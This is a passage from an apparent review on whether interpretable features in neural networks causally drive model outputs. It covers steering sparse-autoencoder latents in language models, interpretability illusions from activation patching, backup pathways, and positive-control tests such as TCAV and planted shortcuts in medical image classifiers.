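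The researchers tried nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. For colon tissue, redrawing about 6% of the tiles was enough to change the classifier's prediction from normal to tumor, with a probability near 1. The head and neck cancer classifier's predictions were much harder to change. When the researchers tried to change its prediction from a tumor without human papillomavirus to one with it, the predicted probability of the virus passed 0.5 only after they redrew half of the tiles, and it reached about 0.7 when they redrew them all. The chosen latent may have captured only part of what that classifier uses, or the generator may have drawn the pattern poorly.

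Six pathologists judged the redrawn tissue without knowing which method had produced it. They preferred *SCALE*'s images to those of other methods in 91.7% of comparisons, and found that 96.7% of its images matched the intended diagnosis. This makes it less likely that the classifier was responding to something that no longer looked like tissue. But a redrawn tile can differ from the original in many ways besides the concept in the latent's label, such as the size of the cell nuclei or the strength of the stain. The pathologists would have tested the label better if they had first described each change in their own words, as DeGrave's dermatologists did.

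## Do the recognized features of language models drive what the models write?

Researchers can test the effect of a language model's features fairly directly by changing a feature and reading what the model writes. The radiology model MAIRA-2 did badly on such a test, because steering with its "telephone" latent added a mention of a collapsed lung to a report. Results for general-purpose language models have been more varied, and the oldest well-known case is a partial success.

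### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favorable. One of the network's 4,096 units had clearly different values after positive and negative reviews. A classifier that used only this unit labeled 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for one that used all 4,096. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

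They also held the unit at a fixed value while the model wrote, and its effect on the text matched its name. At +1 the model wrote praise such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it complained about broken products and wasted money, although some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, then trained sentiment classifiers with and without the unit:

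| Units given to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of them did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment neuron alone. So Radford was wrong to infer that the other units lacked sentiment information. They added little to the sentiment neuron because they carried much of the same information.

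But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so their result doesn't show whether the model's writing depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos cite the experiment as a reason to doubt that single neurons control well-defined parts of a network's behavior, but the experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. (They also cite work by Fahim Dalvi and colleagues in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.) Radford's experiment is more relevant because it shows that the unit can set the tone of a review. To find out whether the model needs the unit for that, someone would have to remove it while the model writes.

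A unit can also predict the output perfectly and have no effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example like Lakkaraju and Bastani's two identical inputs. Two units always have the same value, and the output equals the second unit's value. Plotted against the first unit, the output is a straight line with a slope of 1, but adding 1 to the first unit alone does not change the output.

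The name "sentiment" also leaves out how much the model depends on recent text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units' final values fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Accuracy barely changed for a classifier that used each unit's average over the whole sentence.

### What activates a latent and what it promotes

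*Scaling Monosemanticity* identified a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet as representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying the latent made the model's responses turn to the bridge, as expected from its name, and this is the best-known success with a sparse autoencoder. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered a model with latents related to social biases. Steering changed the model's biases as intended within a certain range of strengths, but it also had effects outside its target. Someone who knows a latent's correct name may therefore predict one of its effects and miss others.

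Some latents with clear names barely have the expected effect at all. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared two latents in Google's Gemma 2 by steering the model as it continued the words "She saw a":

| | "Primary" latent, layer 8 | "Hair" latent, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | A teacher who taught someone's son | A girl in a crowd with messy hair |
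| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The first latent fires on the word "primary", so anyone who saw its top-activating examples would name it easily. But strongly amplifying it makes the model write mostly "school", with only an occasional "primary". The model continues as if it had just read the word "primary", which "school" often follows. (Arad and colleagues count the moderate steering as having no effect, though the teacher may be a trace of one.)

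To calculate the two scores, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would favor most if it went straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent strongly after the words "In my experience," and measure

output score = P(after) − P(before)

P = (1 − r/V) × p

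Here p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third had the opposite pattern. Few latents scored high on both.

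Recognizable latents may still affect the output often, even though the scores show that a latent seldom detects and promotes the same word. The input score measures only whether a latent fires on the same words that its direction favors. The "hair" latent scores 0, but it might fire on words that often come just before "hair", and a linguist could recognize that pattern immediately.

This matters to people who choose latents for steering by their labels. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the number of listed tokens per steered text rose from about 0.5 to more than 1.1. That improvement is partly built in, because the output score and the test use the same list. A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark that also rates whether steered answers are fluent and follow instructions:

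| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad's repeat without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the earlier report's results. Their filter raised scores by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other over their own unfiltered runs, but simply asking the model still worked far better.

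### Labels for both ends

If a latent's inputs don't reveal its effect, researchers can label the effect separately. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write this label from a list of tokens. They either listed the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, or amplified the latent on random prompts and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

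One way to test a latent's label is to steer a model with that latent, then with two others chosen at random, and have a judge pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on outputs usually did better on this test than labels based on top-activating examples, the older method. The older method did better at predicting which inputs would activate the latent, and labels that combined both sources generally did best overall.

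A latent's input and output labels can complement each other. One latent fired mainly on sentences about business and competition, while amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, the labels suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels for 100 latents by hand and found that they were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output label was a broader version of the input label, or the two described different parts of one idea. The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, so the labels for latents in general may match less well.

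Output labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled latents that a public database listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its collection had activated them, so an expert relying on the database would have had no examples to name them from. They wrote prompts using the latents' output labels and the tokens those labels were based on. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so it isn't clear how often these latents would activate in ordinary writing.

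Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent label both ends of 250 latents from Gemma-2-2B. The agent tested its labels, revised them for up to ten rounds, and wrote an account of how the inputs and the effect were connected. For 215 latents, the labels passed the tests at both ends. The team sorted these latents with a language model's help:

| Relation | Share | What activates the latent | What amplifying it promotes |
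|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break | 7.0% | "Progress" and related words | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

In a "shift", a latent responds to one concept and promotes a different but connected one. In a "break", the evidence doesn't establish any connection between the two. Liu and colleagues emphasize that 70.7% of the latents were not equivalent, but a person could roughly predict many of the shifts. Someone who knew that a latent responds to trucks would not be surprised that it promotes "freight" and "loading". Only 7% of the latents had effects with no apparent link to their inputs.

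The line between "equivalent" and "shift" is also blurry, since tourism and tourist destinations could pass for one topic. Two researchers with experience of SAEs independently sorted 40 of the latents into equivalent, shift and break, and they agreed on 70%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.576. The study also reports a kappa of 0.826, but this measures their agreement on whether the agent's account of the connection was plausible (rated at least 4 out of 5), so it isn't strong support for the table.

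Agreement that an explanation is plausible is also weak evidence that it is true. One latent responds to "alone" and promotes words like "horrible" and "cruel". The agent's explanation is that isolation evokes negative feelings. Most people would find that convincing, but if the latent promoted "comforting" and "peaceful" instead, they would probably find an explanation for that convincing too.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their labels help people choose latents for steering. On 500 pairs of concepts and latents in Gemma-2-2B, their selection scored 23.2% higher than no selection and 30.5% higher than Arad's filter, averaged over different shares of latents kept. These figures imply that Arad's filter did slightly worse than no filter. Arad's benchmark results came from a larger model, so the filter's benefit may depend on the model or the test procedure.

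### Predicting an effect from observations

Instead of choosing latents by their labels, many researchers run a model on many prompts and rank latents by how closely their activations track some behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the highest-scoring latents was not the best way to choose them across several steering methods and tasks. Guo and colleagues explain why such rankings can fail.

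The main example is Gemma-2-9B's response to "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 latents as relevant to questions about countries' languages. Removing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The 23rd-ranked latent had therefore been making the right answer less likely on this prompt. Neither removal changed the model's top answer.

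Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required their own method to have outperformed the ranking. The example therefore illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common the problem is. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the 23rd-ranked latent again had the larger effect, but it raised the probability of the right answer by less than 0.02.

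They also prove that observing activations does not in general determine what an intervention will do. The idea can be seen with two prompts and activations that consist of two numbers:

| Prompt | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second | (3, 0) | 3 |

Every model of the following form fits these observations, whatever the value of t:

output = first number + t × second number

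The second number was 0 for both prompts, so the observations contain no information about t. If a researcher steers the model by adding 0.5 to the second number, the output changes by 0.5t, which is +5 if t is 10, −5 if t is −10, and 0 if t is 0. Any correlation, ranking or probe calculated from the two prompts would be identical in all three cases.

The general proof works the same way. It finds a direction perpendicular to every difference between the activations that the prompts produced, then adds a term to the output that depends only on movement in that direction. The term is zero for every observed prompt, so the observations stay the same, but it can have any effect when an intervention moves the activations in that direction. Observations therefore determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect unless the average edit is a linear combination of the observed differences.

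This problem can arise in practice when experiments are small. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11. Eleven prompts give at most ten independent differences, while a model's activations for a single token contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts could cover more directions, and the proof would then rule out less.

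A linguist who names a latent from its top-activating examples has even less information than these statistics, because she doesn't see the model's outputs.

However, researchers who have the model itself don't have to rely on observations. They can calculate its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and estimate

predicted effect = Σ (change to each activation × gradient for that activation)

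For the Turkey prompt, this gave 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd. The measured effects were 0.015 and 0.201, in standardized units of log-probability. Guo and colleagues then took the latents that the statistical method had selected for each of a range of tasks, removed them one at a time from four models, and checked whether the gradient and a probe had predicted the direction of the change:

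| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe appears to do much worse than chance partly because it reads only the last token of the prompt. If a latent fires earlier but not on the last token, the probe predicts no change, which counts as wrong whenever the output did change. This doesn't explain all of the probe's errors, however. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that averaged over the whole prompt, which removed most of this problem, but one of these still predicted the opposite direction from the gradient-based effect in 40% to 54% of cases on the first three models and about 17% on Llama.

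Guo and colleagues also tested which method best identified the latent with the largest steering effect, relative to the size of the change, in 28 combinations of model and task. When they steered each latent at its highest observed activation, the gradient identified the right latent in 16 combinations and the original statistical ranking in three. Random choice would have been right in about 3.3. The gradients and the measured effects came from the same prompts, which favors the gradient. When they removed sets of latents on new prompts, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by simple correlation in all 28 combinations. But the gradient's advantage over the original ranking was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for variation between tasks.

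Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so their predictions become less reliable as changes get larger. At five times a latent's highest activation, the prediction was off by more than half in most cases. Predictions can also be wrong when several latents are removed together. For the prompt about Italy, the gradient predicted that removing a set of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely, but the word's probability fell from 0.622 to 0.593.

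## Does changing a feature and watching the output settle the question?

Intervening on a feature gives better evidence that the model uses it than an expert's recognition does, but the result can still mislead. An edit can change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and removing a feature the model does use can leave the output unchanged. Partly random dictionaries did about as well as a trained one on causal editing, which hints at this problem.

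### Success by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is zero for every input, so all the information travels through h₃.

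We can run the model on x and patch in the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x′. This leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

amount of v in the run on x = x/√2

amount of v in the run on x′ = x′/√2

change to h = (x′ − x)/√2 × v = ((x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, 0)

patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

new output = 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

If x is 1 and x′ is 5, the edit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this edit leaves h₃ at 1. It takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to h₂, which does. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, and neither does patching both in full, which gives hidden values of (5, 0, 1).

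Ablation has the same problem. Setting the amount of v to zero is equivalent to patching from x′ = 0, so the output falls to 0 and v looks essential. A label for v would also pass its test, because the amount of v rises with x on every input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in two language-model settings. In the first, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds it. Attention heads move information between words. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

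The team looked for the signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a direction that has a chosen effect on the output when patched. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | In the layer 8 MLP | In the main stream after layer 8 |
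|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP normally carried the signal, patching all of it should have had a substantial effect. Instead, it slightly strengthened the right answer. The MLP has many dimensions in which directions like h₁ can arise, since its 3,072 activations feed into only 768 outputs, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions that don't affect those outputs. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect in an MLP with random weights, so the layer's position in the network seems to matter more than what it has learned.

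The second setting was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. The conference version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), describes tests on 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, DAS searched an MLP layer for a direction that would, for instance, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions it found had a strong effect, which disappeared when the ignored part of each direction was removed. Patching the whole layer did almost nothing. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing a layer that didn't seem to store it.

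### Is it an illusion?

Members of the team that developed DAS disagree with this interpretation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that even h₃, the route the small network really uses, can fail the test of removing the ignored part. The output doesn't change if h₃ rises by twice as much as h₂ falls, so part of the h₃ direction counts as ignored:

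(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the intended change. But this figure depends on leaving that part at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov's code does, would make h₃ look even worse. The arithmetic gives the opposite result:

| Direction patched (x = 1, x′ = 5) | Whole direction | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, rest rescaled |
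|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Their objection still holds for this network, because neither version of the test picks out h₃ as the better direction. In GPT-2 Small the test did separate the two directions, though the evidence is weaker than the 46.7% suggests. Patching the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the main stream. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They note that the preference for the right name can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of that name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the answer, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference, even if that alone can't change the answer.

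In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for other pairs.

Better data would not settle the main disagreement, which is about what it means for a network to use a direction. Let u = (1, −1, 0)/√2. In normal running, v and u always have equal amounts, and their effects on h₂ cancel. The small network's output can therefore also be written as

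output = x (from v) − x (from u) + x (from h₃)

Under this description, v does carry x to the output, and patching it breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues consider this description legitimate and think a good method should find such structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent in the small network. But they expect to find a direction like v in almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model, and they think it implausible that all these layers carry signals that happen to cancel.

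Makelov's side wants to know which pathway carries the information when the model runs normally, while Wu's side is interested in any variable that controls the output. The two sides share an author, Atticus Geiger, who worked on both the reply and the conference paper. Control may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model. But "the classifier uses pigment network" is a claim about how the classifier processes an ordinary photograph, so it has to meet Makelov's standard.

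### How common is it?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits depended on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS searched a model whose planted pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task got most of their effect from those pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 17% to 76% in the three larger models.

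Planted pathways may be easier to exploit than anything a model develops in training. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on later units leaving their usual range, and in Qwen2.5-7B none did. But when Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions from the search in Qwen, about 30% of the successful edits on the verb task (roughly 50 of 155) relied on later units leaving that range.

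These low rates are only partly reassuring. On the planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of cases in which individual units left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of cases in which each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen also penalized DAS for pushing later activations away from their normal patterns. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

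### Features that seem not to matter

The two bed units in the earlier example hid each other's importance because both were active at once. A backup that is normally silent is harder to notice. Suppose m is 1 if a mole has a pigment network and 0 if it doesn't. One path, p, carries m to the score, and another, q, makes up whatever is missing:

p = m

q = m − p

score = p + q

| Experiment on a mole with a pigment network | p | q | Score |
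|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pigment network normally affects the classifier's output only through p, but removing either path alone leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores pigment network. To see p's effect, the experimenter has to remove p while holding q at its usual value of 0.

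Language models have backup components. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that normally dormant later components can take over when an experimenter ablates an earlier one. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that can do the work of the heads that pick the name.

Sometimes the signal is spread across several attention heads. When Wu and colleagues searched the combined output of all the heads in layer 8 for the name-position signal, patching the direction they found produced the intended answer about 48% of the time. When they searched each head separately, the rate was about 0%. Someone who tested one head at a time and looked only at the final answer would have missed every head that carried part of the signal. The graded measure that Wu and colleagues criticize would help here because it can detect a partial contribution.

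Sparse autoencoders can create the same problem by dividing a concept among several latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe absorption, in which a specialized latent carries a more general property as well. The latent that fired on "sta" but not on "state" may be an example. If so, ablating it would not affect the information about "state".

### Edits that change more than the feature

Many experiments with sparse autoencoders replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and edit a latent at the same time. But the reconstruction is imperfect. If D is the matrix of dictionary directions and e is the error, the original activations are

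h = b + Dz + e

Replacing h with b + Dz′ changes the latents from z to z′ but also deletes e. Suppose the melanoma score is normally 0.80, falls to 0.62 with an unedited reconstruction, and falls to 0.60 when the experimenter also sets the pigment-network latent to zero. The total drop of 0.20 looks impressive, but 0.18 of it comes from the reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this:

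h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, this returns exactly the original activations, which makes a convenient check. But keeping the error e also preserves any information about pigment network that the dictionary did not capture, so that information survives the ablation.

Edits can also push a model into states it never normally visits. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply a feature's values by as much as 15. But an edit doesn't have to be that extreme to cause trouble. They give an example with four activations feeding three units:

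unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is silent on all four inputs. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

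| Class B input | After the edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which no real input activates.

Grant and colleagues point out that pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Staying close to normal activations doesn't guarantee a sound test either. On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than edits that succeeded genuinely. It is still sensible to use values the feature takes on real inputs, and to check whether a smaller edit has a smaller version of the same effect.

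In Grant's example, the average total rises by 0.375, and this average hides the fact that the two inputs crossed over by different routes. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Suppose removing a feature lowers the melanoma score by 0.25 on 80 moles with irregular networks and raises it by 0.15 on 20 moles with even ones:

average change = (80 × −0.25 + 20 × 0.15) / 100 = −0.17

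The average effect is clear, but "removing the feature lowers the melanoma score" is false for a fifth of the moles. Steering can also move the average answer steadily as intended while moving many individual answers the other way. Plotting the change for every input reveals the problem and takes little work. Any explanation of why some inputs respond differently then needs to be tested on new images.

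### What remains for the expert?

A well-controlled edit shows that something in a direction affects the output, but the expert's label for it can be wrong even when the effect is large. If a dermatologist labels a feature "pigment network" but it responds to medium brown, ablating it will still change the melanoma score dramatically in a classifier that relies heavily on color. The size of the change is therefore no evidence that the feature represents pigment network rather than brown.

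Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with features labelled "reasoning". Steering with such a feature may change how a language model works through a problem, even if the feature responds to a stock phrase rather than to reasoning. Researchers can test the label by inserting the phrase into text that contains no reasoning, and by rewording real reasoning to leave the phrase out. Neither test requires intervening on the model, and they could show that the label is wrong even though the steering effect is real.

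The label and the effect can also come from different parts of the same direction, as they did in Makelov's small network. A direction in the melanoma classifier could combine a response to the mesh, which later layers ignore, with a normally inactive route to the score. The dermatologist would see nine meshes and correctly name them. Her label would predict the feature's response to new moles, and patching the direction would move the score. Both tests would succeed, even though the classifier wouldn't normally use this direction to get from the mesh to the score.

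To catch this, the experimenter could take two photographs that differ only in the mesh and patch the whole layer before patching the single direction. If patching the direction changes the score but patching the whole layer doesn't, the direction probably isn't part of the model's normal route to the score. The dermatologist's knowledge is useful here too, because someone has to confirm that the two moles differ only in the mesh, not in color or border.

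## Can the tests be checked on models whose answer is known?

Suppose a dermatologist labels a feature "pigment network", and ablating it leaves the melanoma score unchanged. The classifier may ignore the feature, or the ablation may have missed a real effect. Researchers can't check which is true, because they don't know how an ordinary classifier reaches its score. They therefore build positive controls, which are models trained to rely on a property the researchers choose. If a method can't find the chosen property in such a model, its failure to find a property in another model is little evidence that the property is unused there.

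### Planted signals

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran a test of this kind when they introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. TCAV starts from a property that somebody has already named. To test for pigment network, a researcher collects photographs of moles that have one, adds a set of random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. For each melanoma photograph x, the researcher then calculates

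S(x) = (gradient of the melanoma score with respect to the activations) · v

S is positive if a small step toward the concept would raise the model's melanoma score. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma photographs with a positive S, so it measures how consistent the effect is but not how large. Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain each concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different random photographs and keep only concepts whose TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

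The TCAV paper describes a control experiment in which four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. How often the captions were wrong varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on uncaptioned photographs indicated how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely tracked that accuracy. Fifty online workers were shown heatmaps instead of TCAV scores and judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

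TCAV also helped a doctor understand a real model's mistakes. The model grades diabetic eye disease, and TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a fairly high score for mild disease, although that aneurysm indicates a more severe grade. The model often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor said she would like it to give the aneurysm less weight.

The caption experiment also showed that a network may not use a planted clue. The networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture, even when the caption was always right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by making the original pictures uninformative. They took photographs of two bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered the photographs in one class, for instance with a watermark. If a share r of the labels stays unchanged, then

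highest expected accuracy without the alteration = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a classifier that ignores the alteration should be right half the time. Classifiers with more than 95% accuracy must therefore have used the alteration, and their heatmaps should highlight almost nothing else. SHAP, the best heatmap method, put 69% of its highlighting on the altered area, which covered 40% of the image on average. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any explanation method on models guaranteed to use known features.

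Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice a shortcut they don't suspect. They trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on one of these signals if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class paired with that signal. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag, but often did so even when the classifier ignored it. On photographs of dogs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for matching the tag's location when the classifier relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it didn't.

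In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
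|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made unwarned participants a little more cautious about the shortcut classifier, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject it. This is a problem for blinding, because an expert who knows nothing about likely shortcuts may miss them. A sensible compromise is to tell her about the suspected shortcuts only after she has named a feature, but before she designs a test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

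Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used computer-drawn animals made of blocks, so they could alter one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier. Changing the legs' position flipped 41.7% of its predictions, changing the animal's color flipped 7.1%, and changing the background flipped 2.6%, in no consistent direction. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant:

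| What participants saw | All attributes | Animal's color (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the classifier's score | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactual images helped people notice the color, but slight changes in the background misled some of them. Overall, these images were not significantly better than a simple grid of pictures sorted by score. Participants who saw the concepts did worse than chance, so an explanation can mislead people as well as fail to help them. *Pando* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models trained on known decision trees. It scores an interpretability method by how much the method improves predictions of the model's behavior over methods without access to the model's internals.

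### Clinical signs instead of watermarks

A method that finds hospital tags may still miss a subtle sign of disease. So in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect particular dermoscopic signs and checked whether an audit could identify which sign each one had been trained to detect.

Their audit used an image generator with seven settings, one for each sign on a standard checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures. They raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six settings and the random starting noise fixed, and measured

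effect = average of (logit at 1 − logit at 0)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the classifier's odds of melanoma, so a rise of 3 multiplies those odds by about 20. The researchers repeated this from four starting points, two based on real images and two on typical profiles of benign moles and melanomas.

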